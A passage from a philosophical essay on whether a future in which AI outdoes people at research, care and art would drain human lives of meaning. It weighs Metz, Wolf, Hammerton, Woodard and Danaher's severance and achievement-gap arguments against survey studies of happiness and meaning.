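Kershnar's second objection is that the theory is too intellectual. He describes a peasant in a Jewish shtetl who believes what her rabbi tells her and has a good marriage, three happy daughters and a house full of laughter. Her great-granddaughter is an influential Harvard philosopher and a superb violinist, but she married late, is on slightly strained terms with her adopted daughter and has much less love and laughter. Kershnar thinks the peasant's life is more meaningful and that Metz's theory implies the opposite.

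Metz isn't sure that the peasant's life has more meaning, but he insists that, on his theory, it has plenty. He says that love takes several kinds of intelligence. We imagine what it is like to be the other person, act for their sake, take pride in what they do and come to think of ourselves as part of a "we". The deepest love, in his view, is for a person's character, which explains more about how they live than their looks do. Kershnar replies that small children and chimpanzees can love, and that geniuses don't love better than other people.

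That reply is a good objection to the idea that love requires much reasoning. It doesn't show that the theory leaves love out, because Metz can say that adults love in ways that children can't. But the more Metz includes in "rational nature", the less the word "rational" excludes, and the theory's verdicts then depend mostly on whether the object is fundamental.

David Matheson (2015), in *Fundamentality and Extradimensional Final Value*, doubts that this is enough. He proposes that meaning adds value along a further dimension, as depth does to a flat shape. Meaning always comes with some more familiar value, such as moral goodness, knowledge or beauty, and always makes the total greater than that value alone. Rarity seems to work this way, since writing the first great poem of its kind seems worth more than writing the latest of many equally good ones.

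Matheson compares someone who gives up a little comfort to help weaken an oppressive regime with someone who gives up a great deal to correct an injustice to one acquaintance. On his reading of Metz's theory, only the first act is meaningful, because only it concerns human life in general. If meaning always adds value, the first act should be worth more than an equally moral act without meaning. Matheson has no clear intuition that it is, and he thinks one could reasonably call the second act just as valuable.

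In *Assessing Lives, Giving Supernaturalism Its Due, and Capturing Naturalism*, Metz (2015) answers that what is fundamental to one person's life also counts, and that he never meant to exclude it. Someone who can't do much for humanity may find more meaning in doing a lot for their spouse. He also doubts that meaning always accompanies a more familiar value. A chess grandmaster can reasonably think that becoming a world-class player made their life meaningful, even though being good at chess isn't a moral, artistic or scientific achievement.

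The chess example is encouraging for people in the contented future, because Metz used it long after computers had overtaken the best human players. Rarity would be much less encouraging, because if the extra value came from being among the first to do something, AI would leave very little of it for people. But Matheson uses rarity only to illustrate how a value could add a dimension, without claiming that meaning consists in it.

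### Whether meaning is only a matter of good results

Metz rejects the view that meaning comes from the good results people produce. The simplest argument that AI would destroy meaning combines that view with the claim that AI would produce those results instead. One of Metz's reasons for rejecting the view is that most of us are surer that rescuing thousands of Jewish children from the Warsaw Ghetto gives a life great meaning than that it will have extremely good results in the long run.

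Mark Wells (2015), in *Meaning in Consequences*, sets out three further arguments from Metz's book. The first uses another of Nozick's imaginary machines, which brings about any result at the push of a button. Metz thinks a person who helps a poor community by working hard for it gains more meaning than one who gets the same result by pushing the button or giving away inherited money. In the second, a couple calculate that they would do the most good overall if the wife stayed at home to support her husband's career. Metz denies that this would make her life more meaningful, because meaning also depends on whose life the good things are in. The third is about a Mother Teresa who helps just as many people as the real one but feels alienated from her work. Metz thinks her life would have more meaning if she identified with the work.

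Wells answers that these arguments defeat only simple theories about results. A more flexible theory could hold that a good result is better when someone has worked hard for it, when the benefits go to the right people, or when those who do good appreciate its worth. He also suspects that we dislike the wife's choice because we dislike traditional gender roles. When he imagines two teammates instead, he is less inclined to say that the one who sacrifices has a less meaningful life.

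Metz replies that if such a theory matched his judgments in every case, he would have won, because the dispute was about how to live. That seems right about practical advice. Wells is also right that two theories can imply the same advice but explain it differently, so examples alone can't show which is true.

The machine in the first argument closely resembles the AI of the contented future, though Metz wasn't writing about AI. On a simple theory about results, people in that future could add almost nothing by their own efforts. On Wells's flexible version, a cure that a researcher worked for years to find might be a better result than the same cure from AI, if no patient had to wait for it. So whether a theory is about results matters less than whether it counts effort as part of what makes a result good.

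Metz still thinks results matter, as his ditch examples show. But those examples vary only in whether the ditch helps anyone, so they don't settle whether digging a useful ditch would be less meaningful if a machine would otherwise have dug it.

### Whether people have to produce anything

Metz says people can engage with fundamental conditions by discovering or learning what they are, by protecting them, or by expressing respect or appreciation for them. Learning need not produce anything except the learner's understanding. So the theory doesn't require people to make or change something in the world, though it does require them to use their minds seriously.

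Metz still thinks that creating a great work of art gives more meaning than appreciating one. In 2011 he also suggested, as an optional extra condition, that great meaning requires some advance on the past, such as a new theory, a new artistic style or a real change in people's lives.

In *Conceptualizing great meaning in life*, Iddo Landau (2013) finds problems with the theory with or without this condition. Without it, a student who struggles to understand relativity might have as meaningful a life as Einstein, since the student may have to work even harder. With it, the theory leaves out a scientist who diverts an asteroid, because she only stops things from getting worse. Landau also sees no reason why discovering something should take us further beyond our animal nature than learning it does.

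If great meaning requires an advance, AI would leave hardly any for scientists in the contented future. But if understanding is enough, people could have more great meaning than ever, because AI would keep finding deep truths for them to understand.

### The researcher, the father and the cellist

Landau imagines an Einstein who does everything the real one did, except that another scientist publishes the theory of relativity two days before him. He thinks we probably wouldn't call this man's life highly meaningful. The researcher is in much the same position with every result. But Metz designed the 2011 theory to explain great meaning and left more ordinary lives for later work. So she could lose her chance of great meaning and still have a good deal of meaning in her life.

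Metz's theory also helps answer whether her understanding is worth anything beyond the satisfaction it gives her, which Wolf's theory left open. On Metz's theory, it is if what she understands explains much else about human life. How the heart develops and fails is more likely to qualify than a list of rare mutations. Metz thinks that collecting facts like those on the list, as botanists do when they classify plants, is meaningful only as a means to deeper knowledge. In a future run by AI, she would no longer be needed for that purpose.

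The father does well on this theory. He loves his daughter for who she is, and by raising her he helps her become someone who can make her own decisions. An AI might do this slightly better, but Metz doesn't think meaning depends only on results. The father could even gain meaning by letting AI take over some tasks for his daughter's sake, as the professor does by taking on his colleagues' paperwork.

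Metz's view is harder to apply to the cellist, and he admits that he felt unsure when he wrote about art. He suggests that even music without words may touch on death, fate or the gap between what we aspire to and what we attain. If so, she engages with something fundamental when she works out how to play a quartet, though an amateur stuck on one passage since spring probably doesn't get great meaning from it. Her friendships with the other three players also count as a source of meaning.

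Metz's example of the pill bears on whether she should accept an overnight ability to play that passage. She might play the same notes, but on his view her playing would mean less because the skill wouldn't have come from her own training and effort. That gives her a reason to keep practising when she no longer needs to.

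## The view that meaning is not a separate value

Metz's contrasts show that a meaningful life isn't the same as a pleasant one, but a sceptic can accept them and still deny that meaning is a separate value. A hedonist may deny it because she thinks that only experience counts, in which case people in the contented future have lost nothing. An objective list theorist may instead argue that achievement, knowledge and love are already parts of welfare, so calling their loss a loss of meaning wouldn't identify any further loss.

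### The hedonist's case

The pleasures that hedonists value aren't limited to thrills. They include the researcher's delight when an experiment works, the father's tenderness at bedtime and the cellist's enjoyment of her Sunday quartet. If some of these feelings have faded in the contented future, other pleasures have made up for them.

A hedonist can also explain why the contented future seems to lack something. Until now, people whom nobody needed have often lost money, company and respect, and that made them unhappy. Anyone who has learned to dread uselessness for these reasons may still dread it in a thought experiment where those losses don't occur. The psychologists Hicks and King (2009) review research showing a strong relationship between being in a good mood and finding one's life meaningful, which gives the hedonist some further support. If a good mood makes life seem meaningful,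 judgements about meaning may partly reflect how good a life feels. But the relationship could also arise because a meaningful life puts people in a good mood.

But hedonism about welfare doesn't by itself imply that nothing has been lost. As Hammerton explains, some philosophers defend hedonism against Nozick's experience machine by saying that people who refuse to plug in care about things besides their own welfare. Aaron Smuts suggests that these other things are what give a life meaning. Winning a fake Nobel Prize may feel wonderful, but it isn't an achievement. A hedonist who agreed with Smuts would say that people in the contented future are as well off as ever but may still have lost meaning. To conclude that they have lost nothing, a hedonist has to hold that pleasant experience is the only thing in life worth having for its own sake, which is a much bolder claim.

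Hammerton objects even to the modest version. Suppose scientists kidnap you in your sleep and plug you into a machine that gives you the same kinds of experiences you would have had at home. Your family never gets over your disappearance, but you never notice anything. The kidnappers seem to have harmed you as well as your family, but a hedonist about welfare has to deny that they harmed you.

The kidnapping is a strong objection to hedonism, but it is little help in judging the contented future. The victim has lost all contact with the people she loves and doesn't know it, whereas people in the contented future live among real friends and know what AI does for them. Someone could reject hedonism because of the kidnapping and still doubt that it is bad for people to be unnecessary.

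### The list theorist's case

Hammerton uses the term "deflationary challenge" for the suspicion that theories of meaning are really theories of welfare. He takes it partly from the philosopher Ben Bradley, who noticed that people explain what makes a life meaningful in much the same ways as they explain what makes a life go well for the person living it. Some say a life is meaningful if the person gets what they most want, which is also what desire theorists say about welfare. Wolf combines a person's attitudes with the worth of what they do, as some hybrid theories of welfare do. Others stress achievement, which is on many lists of what is good for people. Hammerton finds the same overlap for life satisfaction, knowledge, love, beauty, creativity and moral excellence.

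The simplest explanation for such a close match is that both sets of theories are about the same thing. If one philosopher lists truth, beauty and virtue as sources of meaning and another lists them as parts of welfare, both mean that these things make your own life better, and it is hard to say what they disagree about. A philosopher who lists them as moral goods would normally be making a different claim, that they make the world better.

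Metz's contrasts between meaning and pleasure don't show that meaning is separate from welfare, because an objective list theorist can say that meaning is the part of welfare that remains when we set pleasure aside.

Kauppinen accepts that meaning is part of welfare but thinks it is still worth talking about. He holds that how well a life goes depends on how pleasant and how meaningful it is, and that meaning comes from valuable achievements that form an appealing story. Hammerton replies that other philosophers had already written about achievement and life stories as parts of welfare without using the word "meaning". In his introduction to Wolf's book, Stephen Macedo says she makes a powerful case for meaning as an essential standard of human well-being, though a list theorist could say almost the same thing.

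The match between the theories is evidence, but it has another possible explanation. People care about a limited number of things, such as love, knowledge and achievement. Anyone who asks what makes a life good in any respect will probably end up with a similar list, even if a life can be good in more than one respect.

### Hammerton's answer

Hammerton himself answers the challenge by arguing that meaning and welfare consist of the same goods, added up in different ways. He borrows the philosopher Thomas Hurka's idea that a life goes better for someone if its goods are well balanced. A person with a fair amount of friendship, knowledge and achievement may be better off than one who has a huge amount of achievement and little else. Hammerton argues that welfare depends on both the quantity of goods and their balance, whereas meaning depends only on their quantity.

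Suppose achievement and friendship were the only goods, and we could measure them in units. Anna has 5 units of each, while Ben has 8 of achievement and 3 of friendship. Ben's life has more meaning, because his total is 11 and hers is 10. Whether his life also goes better depends on how much the imbalance lowers his welfare. Hammerton doesn't give a formula, but he suggests that a little extra imbalance does more harm in a life that is already lopsided. To get this effect, we could subtract a tenth of the squared difference between the two goods from each person's total. Anna's welfare is then 10 and Ben's is 11 − 2.5 = 8.5, so her life goes better even though his has more meaning.

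Charles Darwin had a life like Ben's. Late in life he told one of his daughters that, if he could live again, he would read a few lines of poetry every day. The philosopher Hastings Rashdall thought nobody could wish Darwin had taken time from his work for such things. Hammerton thinks Rashdall was right about the meaning of Darwin's life and Darwin was right about his own welfare. Hammerton says something similar about Derek Parfit, who as a student wrote poetry, played jazz trumpet and took part in politics. Parfit later gave up nearly everything for philosophy and, according to his sister, took two vacations with his partner in 35 years.

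On Hammerton's account, AI could make people better off while making their lives less meaningful. If AI had worked out natural selection first, Darwin might have spent his mornings studying barnacles and his afternoons reading Wordsworth. He would have achieved less, but his life might have been balanced enough to go better for him. But AI can't take away meaning without also taking away something that counts towards welfare, such as achievement, knowledge or friendship. If people in the contented future kept as much of these as before, their lives would be just as meaningful.

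Hammerton says that the quantity of goods matters because people want to make a mark on the world. But the amount of good in a life can differ greatly from the mark it makes. A woman with close friends and a deep knowledge of poetry has plenty of good in her life but may leave hardly any trace. Many people in the contented future would be like her. The goods in her life are a poor measure of its meaning if meaning is the mark a person makes. Meaning could instead be just the total of those goods, but then it isn't obvious why we should treat it as a second value rather than as welfare with balance left out.

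The account also assumes, as Hammerton openly says, that there are several goods and that at least some of them are objective. A list theorist can therefore use it to separate meaning from welfare, but it gives a hedonist no reason to change her mind.

### Woodard's dilemma

Most philosophers in the field believe that meaning is valuable for its own sake and that it differs from everything else that is valuable for its own sake. Woodard (2017), in *What Good is Meaning in Life?*, argues that these beliefs are hard to defend together.

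He starts from the least meaning a life can have, which most people would say is none. Sisyphus's stone-rolling is meaningless, and nothing can be less meaningful than that. Welfare has no such minimum, since a life full of suffering is worse than an empty one, and more suffering would make it even worse. Wickedness, injustice and ugliness have no obvious limit either.

This makes meaning look different from welfare and moral goodness, but also from every other value of the same general kind, so perhaps meaning isn't a value of that kind. Woodard compares it to mattering. Nothing can matter less than not at all, and something can matter without being good, as famines do.

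Metz avoids this problem by allowing negative meaning. On his view, blowing up the Sphinx for fun takes meaning away from a life, and a life full of such acts would be worse than a meaningless one. Meaning, like welfare, can then fall below zero. But blowing up the Sphinx is already bad for moral and aesthetic reasons, and burning science books, another of Metz's examples, is bad for knowledge. Woodard can't see what negative meaning adds to the explanation of why these acts are bad.

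Woodard suggests that meaning may be valuable only because of its effects. People are more likely to find their activities meaningful if the activities really are meaningful, and finding them meaningful keeps people motivated and makes hard work satisfying. He compares this to humour. A joke that really is funny is more likely to amuse people, and its value may lie entirely in their amusement.

Woodard tests the idea by imagining two torturers. Eugene tortures people because he is ordered to. Frederick does the same, but only because it is part of his research into the methods of the Spanish Inquisition, for which he reads obscure history books late into the night. Woodard considers Frederick's project meaningful because it is complex and takes skill, planning and effort. If meaning were good for its own sake, Frederick's torturing would be better than Eugene's in at least one respect, which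 Woodard finds hard to believe.

Wolf would deny that Frederick's project is meaningful, because it isn't worth loving. Woodard answers that if only activities that are good in other ways can be meaningful, it is hard to see how meaning differs from virtue or welfare. This is the weakest step in his argument, because he accepts that one value can depend on others and still be distinct from them. On some theories, for example, welfare consists in enjoying good things, which isn't the same as the goodness of those things. Wolf could say that meaning depends on worthy objects in a similar way. But then her view closely resembles those theories of welfare, which raises Hammerton's challenge again.

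If meaning is valuable only for its effects, people in the contented future need it only if they can't get those effects some other way. They are cheerful and satisfied, so they already seem to have most of the benefits Woodard attributes to meaning. But he leaves open the possibility that a sense of meaning is good in itself, and they might have less of that.

### Giving up welfare for meaning

Suppose a freedom fighter dies for her country's independence when she could have fled and lived comfortably into old age. Her death seems to add more to the meaning of her life than to her welfare. If meaning can rise while welfare falls, they seem to be different values. But defenders of each theory of welfare can describe her choice without mentioning meaning.

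A hedonist can agree that she gave up welfare but say she did it for other people. That made her life morally better, and we don't have to suppose that she also got something for herself. This reply works less well for Parfit, because someone might want a life like his for reasons that have nothing to do with helping anyone. But Parfit clearly enjoyed philosophy, so a hedonist can question whether he gave up much pleasure.

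A desire theorist can deny that the freedom fighter gave up any welfare. If she wanted independence more than everything she could have had in a longer life, dying for it may have been the best way to get what she wanted. On the same view, van Gogh benefited from his fame after death if he had wanted people to appreciate his paintings. But this reply makes self-sacrifice nearly impossible, because anyone who willingly gives up everything for what they want most would count as better off for it.

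A list theorist can reply to Metz, as Kershnar does, that dying bravely brought the freedom fighter one good but deprived her of many others. Hammerton adds that the fighter lost decades in which she could have done other meaningful things, so her sacrifice may not have made her life more meaningful overall.

To show that meaning is separate from welfare as the list theorist understands it, we would need two lives that are equal in every good on her list but differ in meaning. The freedom fighter's two possible lives differ in many goods. The contented future keeps happiness the same but lets people's achievements change, so it isn't such a case either.

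It may be impossible to construct such a case. Whoever describes the more meaningful life has to say what it has that the other life lacks, and the list theorist can then add that to her list. This makes her view very hard to refute, but also less informative. If she adds everything anyone proposes, "welfare" comes to mean whatever is worth having in a life. She and someone like Metz would then disagree only about whether lacking meaning is always bad *for the person* who lacks it, or just makes their life less admirable.

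### Surveys of happiness and the sense of meaning

Psychologists have studied how happiness and meaning differ by asking people about both. Baumeister, Vohs and colleagues (2013), in *Some key differences between a happy life and a meaningful life*, surveyed 397 adults online three times over a month. Participants rated three statements about how happy they were and three parallel statements about how meaningful their lives were, deciding for themselves what the words meant. The two ratings were strongly correlated, at 0.63 and 0.70, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

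The researchers then looked for things that went with only one of the two. For each item in the survey, they calculated its correlation with happiness after adjusting for people's sense of meaning, and its correlation with the sense of meaning after adjusting for happiness. These are some of the results:

| Survey item | Happiness | Sense of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Life is easy | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Good health | 0.31 | 0.04 |
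| Able to buy what one wants | 0.38 | −0.11 |
| Time spent feeling bored | −0.20 | −0.22 |
| Stress | −0.47 | 0.18 |
| Tries to help people in need | −0.06 | 0.23 |
| Time looking after children (parents only) | −0.06 | 0.21 |

The contented future offers an easy life, good health and plenty to buy, which were associated with happiness but hardly at all with a sense of meaning. Helping people and looking after children were associated with a sense of meaning, and AI would make both less necessary.

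People who helped others more were slightly happier, with a correlation of 0.11, but the link disappeared after the adjustment for meaning. Baumeister and colleagues conclude that helping makes people happier by making their lives more meaningful. If they are right, people with nobody to help would need another source of happiness, and the contented future scenario assumes they have one.

Baumeister and colleagues call their results tentative because, with so many correlations, some will look important by chance. They also left out a few correlations that didn't fit the general pattern and made little sense to them, which makes the pattern look tidier than it was. The British Psychological Society adds, in its report on the study, that the findings are specific to North America and depend on how participants understood "happiness" and "meaning".

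A much stronger study has since found a similar pattern in the Netherlands. For *What Makes Life Meaningful?*, Berendsen, Dur and Kesternich (2026) registered their main hypotheses in advance and, in January 2026, surveyed 2,608 people of working age from a panel that represents the Dutch population. Each participant read about three fictional 40-year-olds and rated how happy each one was and how meaningful their life was. The researchers randomly varied the characters' family, job, dedication to work and income to measure how much each detail changed the ratings. Having children made a life seem more meaningful but no happier, while a high income did the reverse. Working in health care or education added a lot to meaning and much less to happiness. Dedication to work added about equally to both.

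The participants' reports about their own lives were similar but less clear-cut. Parents reported more meaning and slightly more happiness, and people with higher incomes reported more happiness and slightly more meaning. The correlation between happiness and meaning was 0.64, almost the same as in the earlier study. When the researchers asked what makes a life meaningful, 53% mentioned helping others and 43% mentioned contributing to society. For a happy life, the most common answers were close relationships and health.

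Berendsen and colleagues also asked how important it was to have each kind of life. On average, people rated a happy life 8.4 out of 10 and a meaningful life 7.4. Just over half rated happiness higher, 38% rated the two equally and 9% rated meaning higher. So most people who want a meaningful life don't seem to want it more than a happy one.

### Meaning in rich and poor countries

The contented future would be extremely rich, so evidence about meaning in today's rich countries might be relevant. Oishi and Diener (2014), in *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life*, compared 132 countries using the Gallup World Poll, an international survey. The Association for Psychological Science's *Residents of Poorer Nations Find Greater Meaning in Life* puts the number of respondents at more than 140,000. People in rich countries were much more satisfied with their lives, but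 people in poor countries were more likely to say that their lives had an important purpose or meaning. This was partly because people in poor countries were more religious, an explanation that held after the researchers took account of education, birth rates and individualism.

*Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life*, a review of 171 findings, reports that within countries, however, individuals who find life more meaningful also tend to be more satisfied with it. Across countries, it cites a correlation of −0.33 between average meaning and average satisfaction. One explanation is that people in harsh conditions turn to religion, which gives them a sense of meaning but can't make up for the conditions. If so, the correlation across countries reflects religion more than whether anyone needs people's work.

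The result may also depend on how researchers measure satisfaction. The Gallup poll usually uses Cantril's ladder, which asks people to place their lives between the worst and the best possible. *Exploring associations of three evaluative subjective wellbeing measures* compares 22 countries and reports that national income per person had a correlation of 0.58 with answers on the ladder, 0.05 with answers to a direct question about life satisfaction, and −0.08 with answers to one about happiness. These figures are imprecise because they cover so few countries, but they suggest that the ladder partly measures material security. *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder* adds that answers to the direct question also correlate more strongly with people's sense of meaning than answers on the ladder do. Rich countries may therefore have less of a lead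 in happiness than the ladder suggests, and the gap between happiness and meaning may be smaller too.

*Financial Resources, Meaning and Happiness* (2022) reports that richer people's happiness depends less on whether they find life meaningful. It suggests this is because they can pay for other sources of happiness, such as extraordinary experiences or having someone else do their chores. People in the contented future would have far more such sources than anyone has today, so they might notice a loss of meaning even less.

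### How people judge the lives of others

Michael Prinzing, Julian De Freitas and Barbara Fredrickson ran six experiments, with 2,539 participants in total, to test what people mean when they call somebody else's life meaningful. How a person felt about their life and what they did for others each affected how meaningful participants thought it was. Enjoying a senseless activity, such as copying out the dictionary by hand, made a life seem more meaningful. But people who did morally bad things didn't seem to have meaningful lives, even when they felt fulfilled.

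The dictionary result fits poorly with Wolf's view that fulfilment adds meaning only if the activity is worthwhile. The result about bad activities suggests that most people wouldn't call Frederick's torturing meaningful, which fits poorly with Woodard's view.

*What makes a life meaningful?* (Fuhrer and Cova, 2022) likewise found that people care about more than feelings. Participants thought a life was more meaningful if the person was competent, successful and engaged in valuable and important goals. The order of the events in a life and how well they fitted together also mattered. People in the contented future could still be competent, but they would find it harder to succeed at anything important that AI hadn't already done.

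People also seem to have an idea of a good life that is wider than welfare. In *The folk concept of the good life*, Kneer and Haybron (2024) described characters who mistreated members of another group with their own society's approval. Most participants were much less willing to say that such a character had a good life, but just as willing to say that the character was happy and well off. This suggests that ordinary people, unlike some list theorists, don't count everything that makes a life good as welfare. It doesn't show that what they add to welfare is meaning, since the experiments were about bad character.

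### Why two concepts need not be two values

Together these studies make it hard to maintain that "meaningful" just means "happy". But two things can have different causes and correlates and still be parts of one value. Friendship and knowledge surely have different causes and correlates, and a list theorist counts both as parts of welfare. She would expect helping others to correlate with one part of welfare and good health with another.

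A hedonist can accept the findings too. The surveys measure what people say about their lives, and people can value things that aren't worth having for their own sake. If participants care about meaning, the hedonist can say they enjoy feeling that their lives are meaningful, or that they are mistaken about what is good for them. More participants or better questions wouldn't prove her wrong, because the disagreement is about what is valuable, not what people think.

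The experiments on judgements about others have a similar limit. People once had separate ideas of the morning star and the evening star, but both turned out to be the planet Venus. Similarly, people could have separate concepts of welfare and meaning even if both pick out the same goods. The findings still carry some weight for philosophers who appeal to what we would ordinarily say, as nearly everyone in this debate does. Anyone who claims that the description "a happy but meaningless life" makes no sense has to explain why thousands of participants had no trouble rating happiness and meaning separately.

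### Whether a happy but meaningless life is worse

For a hedonist, people in the contented future could have happy but meaningless lives and be no worse off for it. If AI cures the patients and the researcher stays just as happy, the only change in welfare is that the patients are better off. But if the father's daughter would be even slightly happier with an AI bathing her, and he would be no less happy, the hedonist would think his insistence on doing it himself makes her worse off and benefits no one.

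A list theorist thinks the researcher can be just as happy and still be worse off, unless she has gained enough of something else, such as time with her friends, to make up for the meaning she has lost. List theorists can therefore share Wolf's worry about the contented future while denying that meaning is a separate value. They would ask a government to protect people's chances of achievement for the sake of their welfare, while someone else might ask it to protect meaning.

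How much the researcher has lost depends on what achievement requires. If solving a hard problem by her own skill and effort is enough, she can keep achieving things as long as there are hard problems and she isn't handed the answers. If an achievement has to add something the world wouldn't otherwise have had, she might achieve nothing even if her work delights her every day.

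## The view that AI would take meaning away by making people unnecessary

John Danaher takes the more demanding view of achievement. He thinks the meaning in a life depends largely on whether a person's efforts bring about something valuable in the world. He argued in 2017 that AI could take away most of that meaning, though he welcomes the end of paid work.

### Danaher's case against work

Danaher (2019), in *In Defence of the Post-Work Future*, sums up and slightly revises the case he first made in 2017. By "work" he means only what people do for pay. He accepts that many people love their jobs and doesn't want to call them deluded. He objects to the system of paid work. It makes sense for each person to take a job, he argues, but the combined result is a labour market that gives most workers little freedom or security, shares income very unequally and takes over much of their time and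 attention. He thinks technology makes this worse because employers can use it to watch their staff more closely and to break steady jobs up into gigs.

Danaher also claims that people would live better without work. Bertrand Russell had defended leisure by arguing that the leisured classes gave the world its advances in civilisation. Danaher thinks this still measures people by what they produce. He prefers the simpler argument that people who have enough to live on and no employer to please can pursue their own idea of a good life. That requires a basic income or something similar, which people in the contented future effectively have.

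He then admits that this hope is naive, because it assumes that machines will take over the jobs people dislike and leave them the activities they enjoy. Technology that could end most paid work would probably also outdo people at scientific discovery and at relieving suffering, which many people find especially meaningful. Even machines that only assisted people might make these activities so easy that people could take little pride in them.

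### The severance problem

The 2017 argument rests on a theory of what gives a life meaning, which Hauskeller (2017), in *John Danaher on Technological Unemployment and the Meaning of Life*, sets out with quotations. Danaher first considers the idea that meaning is a matter of feeling fulfilled. On that view the danger is boredom, and he suggests that social networks and apps that turn leisure into a game could supply the missing pressure and rewards. But he shares the common intuition that even a happy Sisyphus has a meaningless life. He leans towards the view that a life has meaning to the extent that the person brings about objectively valuable states of affairs. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

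1. A life has meaning to the extent that what the person does brings about valuable results.
2. Once machines are much better than people at bringing about such results, machines will bring them about instead.
3. So what people do will bring about few valuable results, and their lives will have little meaning.

This broken link between people's actions and the world is the severance problem. Danaher expects it to be worse in some areas than in others, and he considers the good, the true and the beautiful in turn.

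The true is at risk because science increasingly depends on algorithms that draw conclusions from huge data sets, which leaves people with less and less to contribute. The good is at risk because machines might work out the fairest way to share resources or organise organ donation. Hauskeller objects that distributing organs is an organisational problem, not a moral one. He may be right about the calculation, but patients who get a kidney sooner are better off, which is the sort of result Danaher has in mind.

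Danaher was less worried about art, because he wasn't convinced that machines would make better art than people. He thought people would be left with art, games, sport and hobbies, and that a life limited to these would be poorer. Art now looks less safe, and *All Play and No Work?*, which responds to language models and image generators, includes it among the activities that AI might take over. There is still a reason to treat art differently, however good machines are at it. Only one person or machine can be the first to discover what causes a disease. A new song can be worth having even if someone has already written a better one, although it may be hard to find anyone with time to listen to it.

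The weak point in the argument is the word "instead" in the second step. Machines can be better at something without stopping people from doing it. If a woman in the contented future cooks dinner, her family eats because she cooked, even though AI would have fed them if she hadn't. The link between what she did and what happened is intact. For the medical researcher, AI often already has the result she is looking for, so she can't bring it about, and Danaher's argument applies directly. To apply to the cook as well, the argument needs the further premise that an action adds meaning only if its result wouldn't have happened otherwise, which many philosophers would reject.

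### The achievement gap

Danaher later worked with Sven Nyholm on a narrower version of the argument, about achievement in paid jobs. They adapt the philosopher Gwen Bradford's account of achievement. In the simplest version of their view, people achieve something when they bring about a valuable result, put real effort into it and do so voluntarily. They add that the result mustn't be mostly due to luck, so someone who wins the lottery hasn't achieved their wealth. An achievement gap opens when automation takes away the chance to meet these conditions.

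Automation does the least harm to the condition that the action be voluntary. It might even help, because people who don't need the money are freer to choose what they do. It often reduces effort, since people usually buy machines to save effort. It does the most harm to the condition about results. If a robot builds a car, the workers it replaced didn't produce that result, even if they were willing to try.

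People who keep their jobs can also lose some of the meaning in their work. Someone who maintains the robots helps produce the cars, but only as a road crew helps a band put on a concert without playing in it. Someone who carries out a machine's instructions no longer plans the work. A person who designs the product and directs the machines keeps the most meaning, though Danaher and Nyholm expect few people to have such jobs. In the contented future, AI would be better at designing and directing too.

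The researcher works hard and nobody makes her do it, so only the condition about results is in doubt. Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, points out that Bradford's own account requires only that the activity be difficult and that the person bring about the result competently, not that the result be valuable. By that standard, she still achieves something when she solves a problem that AI solved last year. Danaher and Nyholm accept that people can achieve things of no particular value, such as winning at the board game Go, but they think more valuable results are greater achievements. So she may still achieve things, but much lesser things than a researcher whose results patients need.

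### The striving gap

One could answer that meaning doesn't depend on results. Robert Adams thought Stauffenberg's failed plot gave his life meaning, and perhaps an honest attempt to help patients gives meaning to the researcher's life even if AI succeeds first. The philosophers Sebastian Knell and Markus Rüther think this answer fails. In their view, an intention can give meaning only if it is rational, which requires that the person see a realistic chance of success. Sisyphus could reasonably have hoped to leave the stone at the top on his first climb, but not after thousands of climbs. Likewise, if machines do all the work, nobody can reasonably intend to achieve something valuable by working. Knell and Rüther call this loss a striving gap. Scripter accepts that when people lose the chance to achieve something, they also lose the point of trying.

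Taken literally, the requirement is too strict. A surgeon who operates on a dying patient with a one-in-a-hundred chance of success isn't irrational, and the attempt isn't meaningless if the patient dies. How small a chance is worth taking depends on the stakes and the alternatives. But it is hard to deny the weaker claim that people can't seriously try to do what they are certain they can't do. For example, someone who knows the ferry has left can still run along the quay, but they can't be trying to catch it.

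The weaker requirement doesn't rule out much. Unlike Sisyphus, who can't succeed at all, the researcher can still reasonably hope to understand the disease, and the father to get his daughter to sleep. They face a striving gap only if they aim to provide something that nobody would otherwise have. Knell and Rüther would have to show that these are the aims that matter for meaning, which doesn't follow from the requirement of rationality.

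Unlike the achievement gap, the striving gap also depends on what people believe. If people in the contented future had no idea how capable AI was, they could strive in earnest, though they would achieve no more than before. Few of us would want to close the gap that way, and it would be hard to forget about AI while working alongside it. The philosopher John Tasioulas (2024) suggests that people with jobs in the coming era may be haunted by the pointlessness of what the anthropologist David Graeber called "bullshit jobs", which the people doing them know serve no real need. Tasioulas thinks the main value of work in itself is arguably achievement, which he describes as using our powers to meet difficult challenges for a worthwhile end. A job that AI could do better might still be challenging, but the person doing it might wonder whether it served a worthwhile end.

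### Existential unemployment

Danaher and Nyholm suggest that people who can't achieve much at work could look for achievement elsewhere. *All Play and No Work?* explains that this might not be possible, because AI might also take over work that is valuable in itself, such as research and art. The paper calls that loss existential unemployment. If software takes over a bookkeeper's accounts, she can spend her time on something she finds worthwhile in itself, unless AI has taken over everything of that sort too.

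If research is valuable in itself, it is unclear why AI's greater efficiency should matter, since efficiency normally matters only for getting results. A walk in the hills isn't pointless just because a helicopter would be quicker. Perhaps research is valuable in itself only when it is a real attempt to find something out. Checking a proof that others have already checked can be absorbing, but a mathematician may not care about it as she does about an open problem. If so, the value of her work could depend on what other people and machines already know, even though she doesn't do it for its applications. This explanation is plausible for research but less so for art, because a painter isn't looking for an answer that somebody else might already have.

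*All Play and No Work?* predicts that people would have less incentive to do scientific and artistic work, so humanity might gradually lose its skills. It also predicts that the mere existence of AI would undermine the meaning and value of the work for those who carried on. The first prediction could turn out to be false, but the second would hold even if nobody stopped working.

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Gregory Conti, a colleague of its author, expects AI to destroy the opportunities for achievement through which people develop their abilities and find a vocation. He worries less about people losing jobs than about their losing reasons to strive. The essay partly supports his view, but predicts that AI will make only the lazy duller and may inspire the ambitious to do greater things. That hope is reasonable while ambitious people can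 still use AI to reach results that neither could reach alone, but in the contented future they no longer can.

*All Play and No Work?* rejects Danaher's later proposal that people should retreat into a "utopia of games". It concludes that the threat to meaning gives us a prima facie reason to slow AI down, which other reasons could outweigh. In medicine, the harm to patients very likely outweighs it. Each year of delay is another year in which patients go without treatment, and a researcher who cares about them could hardly ask them to wait so that she can be the one to help. Delay would do much less harm in philosophy or painting, but it is hard to see how anyone could slow AI down in those fields alone.

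### If meaning comes from helping others

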